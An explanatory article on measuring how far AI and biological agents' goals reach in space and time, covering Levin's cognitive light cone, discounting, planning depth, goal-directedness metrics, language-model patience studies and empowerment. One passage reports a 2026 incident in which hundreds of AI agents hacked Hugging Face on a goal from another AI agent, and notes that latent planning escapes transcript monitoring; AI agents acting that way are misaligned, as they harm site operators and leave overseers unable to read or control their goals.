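# Measuring how far the goals of AI agents reach in space and time

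## What it means for a goal to have a size

Goal scope is the distance, in space and time, to the outcomes an agent works to bring about. A bacterium that swims towards sugar deals with its immediate surroundings over the next few moments. A government that builds a sea wall deals with a whole coastline over several decades. In 2019 Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposed that this property could put any two minds on the same scale, whether they belong to a dog, a sheet of cells, a robot or a computer program. He used the term "cognitive light cone" for the boundary, in space and time, of the goals a system can represent and pursue.

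The proposal has a practical use in artificial intelligence. The first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, describes newer systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Researchers were already concerned about how far the goals of such systems would extend before most of the systems existed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) focused on "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations, and assumed that AI systems would learn some such goals as they became more capable. Its reasons included that developers may train systems directly on long tasks, such as scientific research, and that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions because they are simpler. The definition combines properties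 that need to be measured separately, since a goal can cover many kinds of task and still concern only the next five minutes.

### A goal as a state that a system restores

In everyday speech, a goal is something a person has in mind. Control engineers use the word without implying a mind, and Levin (2019) follows them in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*. A thermostat, for example, stores a set point, say 20 degrees. It compares the room's temperature with the set point, switches the heating on if the room is too cold, compares again, and switches the heating off once the two match. This is called a test-operate-test-exit loop. For Levin, any feedback system of this kind has a goal, which is the state it reaches and then returns to after a disturbance.

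That definition doesn't require awareness, and what it does require can be seen in behaviour. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, describes two signs: plasticity, which is reaching the same end from different starting points, and persistence, which is reaching it despite interference. A salamander's leg, cut at any height, regrows the missing part and then stops. Tadpoles whose eyes and jaws start out in the wrong places still grow largely normal frog faces, with the organs moving along paths they never take in ordinary development. These goals also have a size. No single cell represents the length of a leg. That set point belongs to the tissue, and it is far larger than any of the cells that restore it.

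Levin defends the claim that a thermostat has a goal against the objection that this is only a figure of speech. He argues that fully developed goals must have evolved from something simpler, and that a circuit that holds one quantity steady is the best candidate for the simplest case. He also thinks we should attribute goals to something only when doing so improves our predictions. Thermodynamics already predicts what a thermos flask does, so we don't need to say that the flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold. But Newton's laws alone cannot predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go next.

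The reply makes goals depend partly on the observer. Levin accepts this, calling estimates of a system's agency observer-dependent and open to revision. This makes measurement difficult, because two researchers with different models of the same system could credit it with different goals, and so with goals of different sizes. On Levin's terms, the model that predicts better is preferred, but researchers have to test the models' predictions before they can choose between them.

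The same dispute arises over software. Levine describes an old reflex to say that a program cannot have goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator. He thinks this is right about calculators and compilers but less and less useful for AI agents, because when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to let researchers measure either one in an AI system or establish that the system has none, and he presents this as work for mathematicians.

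### Levin's diagram

In physics, a light cone contains the events that a signal travelling no faster than light can connect to a given place and moment. Levin adapts this diagram by putting an organism at the centre. The vertical axis is time, with the past the organism remembers below the present and the future it can anticipate above. The horizontal axis combines the three dimensions of space and shows how far from itself the organism can measure conditions and try to change them. Every organism can then be drawn as a shape on the same chart, and the scheme sets no upper limit on the shape's size.

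Levin plots a tick, a dog and a human. The tick senses and acts on what is right next to it, with hardly any memory or foresight. The dog remembers a good deal, plans only a little way ahead and cares about its local area. Humans have an average memory on the order of a hundred years, look decades ahead, and sometimes try to change things on a planetary scale.

These placements are assertions. Levin calls the scheme "semi-quantitative", offers the animals as illustrations, and writes that much more work is needed before anyone can apply it directly to animal behaviour or AI. The figures for the dog are loose. In one passage of the 2019 paper, Levin writes that a dog cannot care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. In another, he writes of next month and the adjacent town. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, gives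 100 miles and two months. These statements are compatible, because a dog that cannot care about an event two weeks away cannot care about one two months away either. But each gives only a point assumed to lie outside the boundary of the dog's concern, and the boundary could be anywhere short of that point.

The cone's shape also makes its size hard to measure. In physics, the cone widens with distance from the present. In the version that Levin's 2022 paper describes, the figure is widest at the present and fades toward the past and future, as memories become less reliable and predictions less accurate. Because it has no exact edge, a researcher would have to choose a cut-off to report a size, such as the distance at which the agent still succeeds half the time, and a different cut-off would give a different size.

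Levin's most concrete example of a goal changing size is cancer. Healthy cells cooperate to maintain an organ, which in a human body can last up to a century, longer than the individual cells. Cancer cells, isolated from their neighbours' electrical signals, multiply and migrate as free-living cells would, and may kill the body and themselves within a year. Levin describes this as the cell's goals shrinking in both space and time. He can cite an experiment in which researchers made normal pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like spreading cancer cells by changing the voltage of a specific group of cells. This is good evidence that electrical communication maintains the cooperation. However, the experiment does not measure the century or the year, which are Levin's interpretation of what the cells were working towards.

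### What lies inside the boundary

Levin and his co-authors have defined the light cone in several ways, and the differences matter for measuring it. The 2019 definition includes the events that a system can "measure, model, and try to affect". An event must meet all three conditions, so a distant galaxy that an astronomer can measure and model but not affect falls outside the light cone.

By 2022 Levin had distinguished the size of an agent's goals from the range of its senses. He explained that the distances on the diagram show the size of the goals an agent can represent and work towards, from satisfying hunger to engineering a planet. An owl's ability to hear a mouse across a field does not by itself increase these distances.

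Doctor and colleagues go further and define the boundary by care. They call the gap between the current state and the best state stress, and they define care as concern for relieving it. They draw two cones, a physical one for the states that an agent can reach and a "Care" one for the states that matter to it. An agent can care about something too distant in space or time for it ever to interact with, and it may be able to reach states that it does not care about. This is a large change from 2019, when an event had to be measurable to count. It also raises the question of what an observer should look at to tell what an agent cares about. The paper's best answer is effort, meaning what the agent spends energy on despite disturbances and unfamiliar situations.

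The newest version, in Pezzulo and Levin's *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), no longer treats the chart's two axes as enough. They call the drawing a useful approximation of something with many dimensions. Besides range in space and depth in time, they list the size and complexity of the goals, the variety of means for achieving them, the structure of the problems, and the range of other beings the agent cares about. These dimensions are related but need not increase together. In their example, a honey bee may navigate across a relatively large area while its behaviour has little depth in time.

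If that is right, one number cannot describe a light cone, and which of two agents ranks higher may depend on the dimension one picks. Instead of the common scale for all minds that Levin originally promised, there would be a set of scales, each comparing agents along one dimension. Pezzulo and Levin suggest a statistical tool, the Markov blanket, which is the set of sensing and acting variables through which the inside of a system and its surroundings influence each other. They take it to describe the system's power to model and control its environment, and so to determine the span of the cone. A blanket can show where an agent ends, but measuring how far its goals reach beyond that boundary requires some other kind of evidence.

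### Sensing, effects and aims

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish three distances. The reach of sensing is how far away an agent can detect conditions. The reach of effects is how far away its actions change things, whether or not it aims at those changes. The reach of aims, which is what goal scope refers to, is the distance to the outcomes that the agent adjusts its behaviour to bring about.

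A household thermostat senses the temperature where it hangs. Its effects reach much further, because the boiler burns gas and some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Its goal is limited to the present temperature of one room. If it were connected to a weather station on another continent, it would sense conditions across an ocean, but its goal would still be limited to that room.

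A virus that spreads worldwide affects every continent for years, but it spreads by short steps, one cell and one host at a time. Pezzulo and Levin make a similar point about simple organisms, which influence their environment at the scale of millimetres and milliseconds, though these small influences can compound into much wider ones. Nothing in the virus tracks the number of infections worldwide. If a quarantine halts the spread in one country, no particle elsewhere changes its behaviour to compensate. Natural selection may favour more contagious variants, but it works through the number of copies each variant leaves and does not depend on any future state of the world.

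Pezzulo and Levin also mention people who work towards stable global food prices in the coming century. Such a person may have no effect at all, but her aims still extend around the world and past her own death. We can tell because a credible forecast of failed harvests in 2080 would change what she does this week. In general, the test is to change the prospects of the distant outcome, keep everything nearby the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

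The test is hard to run because the same behavior can serve a short-term goal or a long-term one. A person whose work concerns the year 2080 may be doing it for the salary they receive on Friday. Similarly, an AI system that writes a hundred-year plan for the world's food supply may be aiming only to finish the document.

### Size and complexity

Goals also differ in difficulty, which is easily confused with size. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, an agent's power to perceive and change its environment, is close to the reach of effects. The paper compares goal complexity to a maze, which gets harder with more steps to the exit, more choices at each junction and more things to do in parallel. Its scale for goal complexity has six levels. At the lowest,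 there is no goal, and so no agent. At the next, the agent pursues a single goal fairly directly. In the middle, it breaks a complex goal into sub-goals. At the top, it can generate its own goals without limit and interpret instructions that leave much unsaid.

None of these levels is defined by distance, and a goal's complexity doesn't determine how far it reaches. Beating a strong player at Go is a complex goal, but it is confined to one board and a few hours. Burying a sealed box for somebody to open in a hundred years is a simple task that takes an afternoon, but its outcome is a century away. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention Kolmogorov complexity as one measure, which here means the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. The goal "No smallpox anywhere, ever again" has a short description, but it covers the whole planet for all future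 time.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a more formal version of the same quantity, using two numbers to characterise an agent. The goal depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence for which the agent's performance is guaranteed, and δ limits how far its chance of achieving such a goal can fall short of the best chance any agent could have. An agent with a larger *n* and a small δ can reliably complete longer sequences of sub-goals. But sub-goals have no fixed duration or extent. A program might complete a hundred of them inside one computer in under a second, while a landowner who plants an oak pursues a single one that takes eighty years.

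Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest gauging the complexity of an AI system's goals by the length of the tasks it can reliably carry out, relative to typical human effort. This length is given in hours, but it measures how much work a task takes, not how far into the future the goal reaches. For example, a person could spend an hour on a plan for the next century or a month preparing for a dinner party.

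### What an AI agent consists of

Most of the AI agents discussed here are language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues. It reads text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and writes one token at a time. Its context window is the most tokens it can consider at once, including its instructions and what it has written so far. Many models write a chain of thought, which is text they produce while reasoning, before they answer or act.

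A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and memory. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once.

Suppose someone asks such an agent to repair a faulty program. The scaffold places the request and a list of files in the context window. The model writes a chain of thought and then a command that runs the program's tests. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the context. Some tests fail, so the model writes a correction and the scaffold runs the tests again. This repeats until they all pass. The process is a test-operate-test-exit loop, and its set point is a state in which every test passes.

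*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an ordinary software process as executing a program, and an agent as pursuing a goal by generating and revising courses of action. Because an agent has limited information, resources, authority and time, it must also decide how much computation and money to use on each decision. This complicates measurement, because an agent that looks three steps ahead may be unable to look further, or it may be saving computation on an easy problem. Levin's cone concerns the largest goal a system can pursue, so the goals we observe it pursuing only show that the cone is at least that large.

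Goal scope also depends on the scaffold. A context window limits how much of the past a model can use, but a scaffold can extend this by letting the model save notes to a file and read them later. A model with no tools can affect the world only through the person who reads its text. With an email account and a payment card, the same network can have effects much further away. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that an agent's profile can vary hugely with its tools and environment even when the underlying model is the same. Any measurement of goal scope therefore applies only to a particular model in a particular scaffold.

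An AI agent is easier to study than a dog in one respect, because we may be able to read its goal in its chain of thought. Levine points to the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and the goal turned out to have come from another AI agent, with no human behind it. Levine also notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything out. Transcripts don't show this latent planning, which happens in the model's internal activity.

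Researchers already have ways of measuring several quantities that lie close to goal scope, each with its own unit:

- Planning depth, in steps: the number of future steps that influence the step an agent takes now.
- Influence, in bits: an agent's empowerment, which is the most information that its actions can carry into later states of its surroundings.
- Task length, in hours: the task time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
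- Goal persistence, in hours or turns: how long an agent keeps working towards the same goal despite interruption, distraction or lost memory.
- Reach through tools, in machines, accounts and places: how far an agent's actions travel through the software and networks open to it.

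## Reading how far ahead an agent looks from its choices

An observer can learn something about how far ahead an agent plans without knowing its internal workings. The observer offers the agent a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, varies the amounts and the delay, and notes when the agent's choice changes. Psychologists and economists measure people's patience this way. Engineers often do the reverse, picking a level of patience and training an AI agent to have it.

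### The discount factor

In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good outcomes, designers usually make future rewards count for less than immediate ones by using a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ times its size. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1−γ). This total is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

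Suppose an observer offers an agent 1 unit now or 2 units after 10 steps. The agent is indifferent if its discount factor γ satisfies 2γ¹⁰ = 1, which makes γ about 0.933 and the effective horizon about 15 steps. If the agent waits, its γ is higher than 0.933, and if it takes the single unit, its γ is lower, so one choice only bounds γ. For example, agents with horizons of 20 steps (γ = 0.95) and 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999) both wait. The observer can distinguish them by increasing the delay to 100 steps. The 2 units are then worth about 0.01 to the first agent, which takes the 1 unit, and about 1.8 to the second, which still waits.

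The observer could also keep the delay at 10 steps and make the later reward smaller. An offer of 1.02 units after 10 steps separates agents with horizons longer than roughly 500 steps from those with shorter ones. But the observer would then be inferring a horizon of hundreds of steps from a wait of ten, which works only if the agent discounts by the same factor at every step.

An agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond its effective horizon. With γ at 0.933, the effective horizon is about 15 steps, but a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 1/1,000, so the agent will wait 100 steps for a little over 1,000 units rather than take 1 unit now. Strictly speaking, its planning depth is unlimited, and the 15-step figure describes only how quickly the weight falls with delay.

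An agent can also act impatiently for reasons other than how much it values the future. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, lists four mechanisms that observers often mistake for discounting: uncertainty combined with risk aversion, diminishing returns, subsistence thresholds and the value of information. If an agent expects a 5% chance at every step that the offer will lapse, it behaves exactly like an agent with γ at 0.95, even if it doesn't discount at all. With diminishing returns, 2 units might be worth only 1.41 times as much to the agent as 1 unit. Indifference in the first example would then put γ at about 0.966 and the horizon at 29 steps, about twice the earlier estimate. To isolate γ, an observer has to know what the agent believes about the offer and how much it values the rewards.

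### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Some agents look ahead only a fixed number of steps. An agent with *k*-step look-ahead adds up the rewards it can collect in its next *k* steps and ignores any that come later. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some environments, such an agent's total reward falls short of the best possible total by at least *R* × (*H*−1)/(*k*+1), with the fraction rounded down. Here *H* is the episode length, or the number of steps in one complete run of the task, and *R* is the largest reward a single step can give.

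The proof constructs such an environment as a series of forks, each with a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for the first *k* steps. On the next step the good path gives a reward of *R* and the decoy gives none, and both then lead to the next fork. An agent that looks only *k* steps ahead can't distinguish the two paths, and the proof assumes that it breaks ties in favour of the decoy. It therefore takes the decoy at every fork and finishes with no reward. In an episode of 101 steps, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead can miss 20 rewards, and one that looks 9 steps ahead can miss 10.

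In the worst case, where every reward lies just beyond the agent's look-ahead and every tie is broken the wrong way, the loss grows in proportion to *H*/(*k*+1), so an agent with a fixed look-ahead can fall further behind as tasks get longer. Many real tasks offer early clues about what comes later, and an agent with a short look-ahead can do well by following them. A good score on a long task therefore does not prove that the agent looked far ahead.

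An observer could also use the forks to distinguish a discounting agent from one with *k*-step look-ahead, although Wang and colleagues do not do this. The observer would move the reward further past the fork until the agent stopped preferring the good path, and then increase the reward. A discounting agent would eventually return to the good path, whereas an agent with *k*-step look-ahead would ignore the reward however large it became.

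Wang and colleagues also tested a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on questions that required moving from fact to fact through a database. When the model picked each move by how promising it looked immediately, accuracy fell rapidly as questions required more moves. Simulating two steps ahead slowed the decline. When the researchers forced the correct first move, all the methods performed equally well, so most of the lost accuracy came from bad first moves. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning in language models is not planning. However, they treat reasoning as picking the best-looking next step, and a model may consider later steps in its chain of thought or through latent planning.

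### Planning horizon as a design setting

Developers of tool-calling agents use "planning horizon" to mean something else. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of steps an agent plans before it runs any tools. To find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, a step-by-step agent looks up Google, reads the result, decides what to do next, and so on. A full-horizon agent first writes out all four tool calls: find Google, find Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare. The scaffold then runs the calls, and the model makes a new plan only if one fails.

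Otani and colleagues compared step-by-step planning with full-horizon planning on about 3,000 questions, using four language models. They found no statistical evidence that step-by-step planning was more accurate, even on questions that needed longer chains of tool calls, more parallel branches or more exact inputs. Full-horizon planning used a third to a half as many tokens. The questions were well defined and had stable data sources, and they note that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work, where an agent has to find something out before it can decide what to do.

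This setting reveals little about goal scope, because the developer chooses it and both agents pursue the same outcome, a correct answer to the question. An agent that writes down one step at a time may still have chosen a step because of what it expects five steps later.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The tests described so far assume that the observer knows what the agent wants, and they measure how far ahead it will look to get it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (NeurIPS 2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start with a guess about the goal and measure how much the guess helps to predict behaviour. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They attribute a goal to an agent if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, a standard that they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and that is close to Levin's.

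To calculate MEG, the observer first writes the suspected goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The observer then finds the most random behaviour that achieves each possible level of success at that goal. Using the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal. From these candidates, the observer picks the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices. MEG is the average log-probability that this candidate gives the choices, minus the log-probability that random guessing would give them.

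In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A model that assumes the mouse wants the cheese predicts its choices with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MEG is always zero for outcomes that an agent cannot affect, so someone who works for stable food prices in 2080 but has no influence on them does not count as directed towards them.

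A researcher could use MEG to test goal scope by varying how far away the goal is, although MEG itself does not include distance. This is an inference from MEG's definition, and Mac Dermott and colleagues did not run this experiment. Suppose a signal shows a mouse which of two tunnels will contain cheese in *d* days, and the mouse has to pick a tunnel now. The researcher calculates the mouse's MEG for having cheese on day *d*, then repeats the test with longer delays. The longest delay at which the score stays above zero would estimate how far ahead the mouse's goal reaches. This estimate could be too low, because a mouse that cannot understand the signal would score zero however patient it is.

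The signal has to vary because of a theorem in the paper. If an agent's choices affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. If the cheese always appeared on the left, a mouse that wanted next week's cheese would behave just like one that preferred the left tunnel. When the signal varies, the mouse goes left on half the trials and right on the rest. Liking one tunnel then predicts nothing and scores zero, while wanting the later cheese scores up to 0.69. But a mouse that followed signals out of trained habit would also pass, so the researcher would have to check whether the behaviour continued once the signals stopped predicting cheese.

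Other properties of MEG limit the test. The maximum score increases with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one choice between two options to 6.9 for ten, so scores for near and distant goals can be compared only as shares of their maximum. Easy goals also produce low scores. When Mac Dermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the optimal agent's score for reaching it fell, because more behaviours would have reached it anyway. A very large goal that is easy to satisfy would therefore leave little evidence for MEG to measure. The calculation also requires running different behaviours in the agent's environment, and it may be intractable for large problems. Choosing the wrong variables can make the result meaningless. For example, almost any system looks perfectly directed towards its own actions, so the score would mean little for a language model judged on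 the text it writes.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) varied the distance to a goal, although it did not use MEG. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. The model could see the whole grid and was supposed to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The researchers compared each move with the best available one. Accuracy fell as the goal got further away and as they added more walls.

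They also placed keys in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way and the model needed the key, it reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it was biased towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, a useless key on one of them lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. The effect is small, and individual moves were slightly more accurate with the key than without it. Still, someone who watched the model turn aside for a key might wrongly conclude that its goal was the key, only a few squares away, when its instructions named a goal on the far side of the grid.

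The fall in accuracy with distance has a similar problem. Limited goal scope could produce it, but the cause may instead be a poor internal map of the grid. When the researchers reconstructed the model's map, many of its wrong moves were correct according to that map.

### Asking language models to choose between sooner and later rewards

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models the economists' question, offering them a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after a delay *t* is worth its size divided by (1 + *kt*). On such a curve, the discount from one month to the next shrinks as the delay grows, so no single γ describes the agent. The weights also add up to infinity over all future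 months, so the curve gives no finite effective horizon.

The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, but the main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. There may be many such models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a sum today or a larger one later, up to $85, and measured how often they chose to wait. Discounting predicts that they will wait more often when the later reward is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

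Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, ran a more careful version of the test. They had models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's answers and scored how consistently the answers matched it. As a check on ability, they also told models which interest rate to use and counted how often they chose correctly. Most of the recently released models did well on both measures. Varying the user's name across 36 options barely changed the rates.

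These interest rates are hard to interpret as horizons. A constant rate of 5% a year corresponds to an effective horizon of 20 years, and the highest rate Fish and colleagues consider, 20%, corresponds to 5 years. Taken literally, these rates would mean that every model looks at least five years ahead, even a chatbot that keeps no memory of the user after the conversation ends. The model is also advising on somebody else's money in this test. A good adviser would compare the offer with what a savings account pays, so the answer may reflect what the model knows about interest rates.

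A model's patience also depends on its instructions. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. This is consistent with the result on names, because a request to think long-term is relevant to the choice, while a user's name is not. A measured discount rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

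Small differences in presentation may matter as well. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied twelve models' attitudes to financial risk. The models ranked investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences shifted when an option changed position in the list or when the researchers added a plainly worse option. These shifts appeared only when a model was close to indifferent. Buchanan and Foster did not study time, but researchers calculate discount rates from the point of indifference, so the same instability would affect those rates. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. For moral dilemmas, *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer that two actions were equal or that the choice depended on something else, and tests of patience could allow the same answers.

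### Whether stated patience predicts behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state with the decisions they make in concrete situations. Choices about imaginary money fall somewhere in between, because the model makes a choice but never receives the money or waits for it.

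*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether patience on a questionnaire carries over to a decision where time matters. On a standard 27-question test of patience, the models discounted the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people did. Writing out a chain of thought made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

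The researchers then gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years away. Only the six-month option could pay out in time, but the model picked the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. Its answers depended on the position of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, its preference did not change when the options swapped places. Among the 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple either-or rule that failed at longer horizons.

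For Qwen3-4B, a stable preference about time did not predict sensible use of a deadline. This result comes from a questionnaire, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues list multi-turn and agentic settings as future work. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) partly fills this gap by adapting the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. At each step, the agent can take a small reward or hold out for a larger one. A companion benchmark, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), runs minute by minute with several agents and analyses how long they wait. Repeating the choice tests whether a model stays patient, which a single question cannot do. But the minutes are simulated, and to wait, the model only has to produce another turn of text.

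A direct test would be to give models with known discount rates a long job in which early effort brings benefits much later. A programming agent, for example, could use part of a fixed budget to write automated tests that would only save work near the end. Researchers could then vary the project's planned length and check whether models with lower discount rates wrote more tests in the long projects. They would also have to compare models of similar skill, since a weak programmer might skip the tests because it could not write them.

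## Measuring how much an agent can influence, in bits

A patient agent may value next year's rewards without being able to change anything that happens next year. Empowerment measures that ability as the most information an agent's actions can carry into later states of its surroundings. Researchers can calculate it without knowing what the agent wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a general-purpose motive for artificial agents, so that designers would not have to invent a new scoring rule for every task.

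### Information and channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. In general, the entropy of equally likely outcomes is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Entropy is lower when some outcomes are likelier than others. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

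Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to set a light switch up or down. If the switch works, an observer who learns its position also knows whether the lamp is on, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 bit. If the wire is broken, the mutual information is zero. If a fault makes the lamp do the opposite 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

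These figures depend on how the person uses the switch. Someone who always leaves it on produces no mutual information, because neither the switch nor the lamp ever varies. Channel capacity avoids this dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce. A working switch has a capacity of 1 bit even if nobody touches it. In communications engineering, capacity is the fastest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. Empowerment applies the same measure to the agent's surroundings, with actions as the input and a later state as the output.

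### Counting the places an agent can reach

The *n*-step empowerment of an agent in state *s* is max *I*(*A*₁ … *A*ₙ ; *S*ₙ | *s*), where *I* is mutual information, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the next *n* actions, and *S*ₙ is the state the agent observes after them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that when every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

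On an endless grid, an agent can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay where it is. Since 4*d* cells lie exactly *d* steps away, the agent can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps, including its own. That is 5 cells (2.3 bits) in one step, 13 cells (3.7 bits) in two, and 221 cells (7.8 bits) in ten. There are nearly ten million sequences of ten actions, but they lead to only 221 cells.

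Beside a long straight wall, the agent can reach only 121 cells in ten steps, and its empowerment falls to 6.9 bits. The wall removes almost half the cells but lowers empowerment by less than one bit, because losing a full bit would mean halving the number of reachable cells. In a 10×10 maze from the original work, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, depending on where the agent stands. This corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells, compared with 61 on open ground.

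Noise also lowers empowerment. Suppose that on one step in five, a gust of wind drops the agent at random on one of the five cells it could have chosen. All five cells are still within reach, but one-step empowerment falls from 2.3 to 1.4 bits because the agent's choice no longer fully determines where it ends up. In less regular cases, researchers calculate empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by making all action sequences equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average, until the result stops changing.

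### Agents that react as they go

The *n*-step formula describes an open-loop agent, which chooses all its actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. A language-model agent is closed-loop, because it reads the result of one command before writing the next. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings, but *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gives an example where it makes a large difference. In a noisy grid, an agent that starts in the middle and follows a fixed plan quickly becomes more likely to be reset as the plan gets longer, so its estimated empowerment falls. If the agent can react at every step, its empowerment grows with the number of steps. An open-loop calculation would therefore wrongly assign higher empowerment to a corridor in the corner than to the open middle.

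Feedback also makes ordinary mutual information misleading. A man who takes an umbrella whenever the morning is wet will mostly be carrying it on wet afternoons, so his umbrella and the afternoon rain share information even though he has no influence on the weather. Directed information avoids this error by measuring how much the actions so far improve the prediction of each observation, given all the earlier ones. Once we know that the morning was wet, the umbrella tells us nothing more about the afternoon, and the directed information is zero. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information from actions to observations that any behaviour could produce.

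*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) extends this definition by letting the analyst pick one window of time for the actions and another for the observations, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) explains. The analyst can then measure how much an agent's actions in its first hour could affect what it observes a week later, while ignoring everything in between. The same work defines plasticity by reversing the direction, as the most information that an agent's observations can carry into its later actions.

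### Influence that serves no goal

Capacity includes influence over things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far this can mislead an AI assistant that tries to help a person by increasing that person's empowerment. The paper starts from a list of goals the person might have. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, or how much an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

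Goal revelation provably cannot exceed the directed information that the person's actual behaviour generates, which cannot exceed empowerment. It also has a lower bound, which rises as the person becomes able to attain the goals on the list more reliably. High attainment therefore guarantees high revelation and high empowerment, but a person can have both without being able to attain the goals reliably.

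In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The assistant can offer a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories and empowerment is 9 bits. The assistant can instead disable the switches and let the person reach any of the four goals. The person then reaches one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaches none, so there are only 13 possible histories and empowerment is 3.7 bits. Goal revelation is zero with the switches and 2 bits without them, which is the maximum for four goals. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches.

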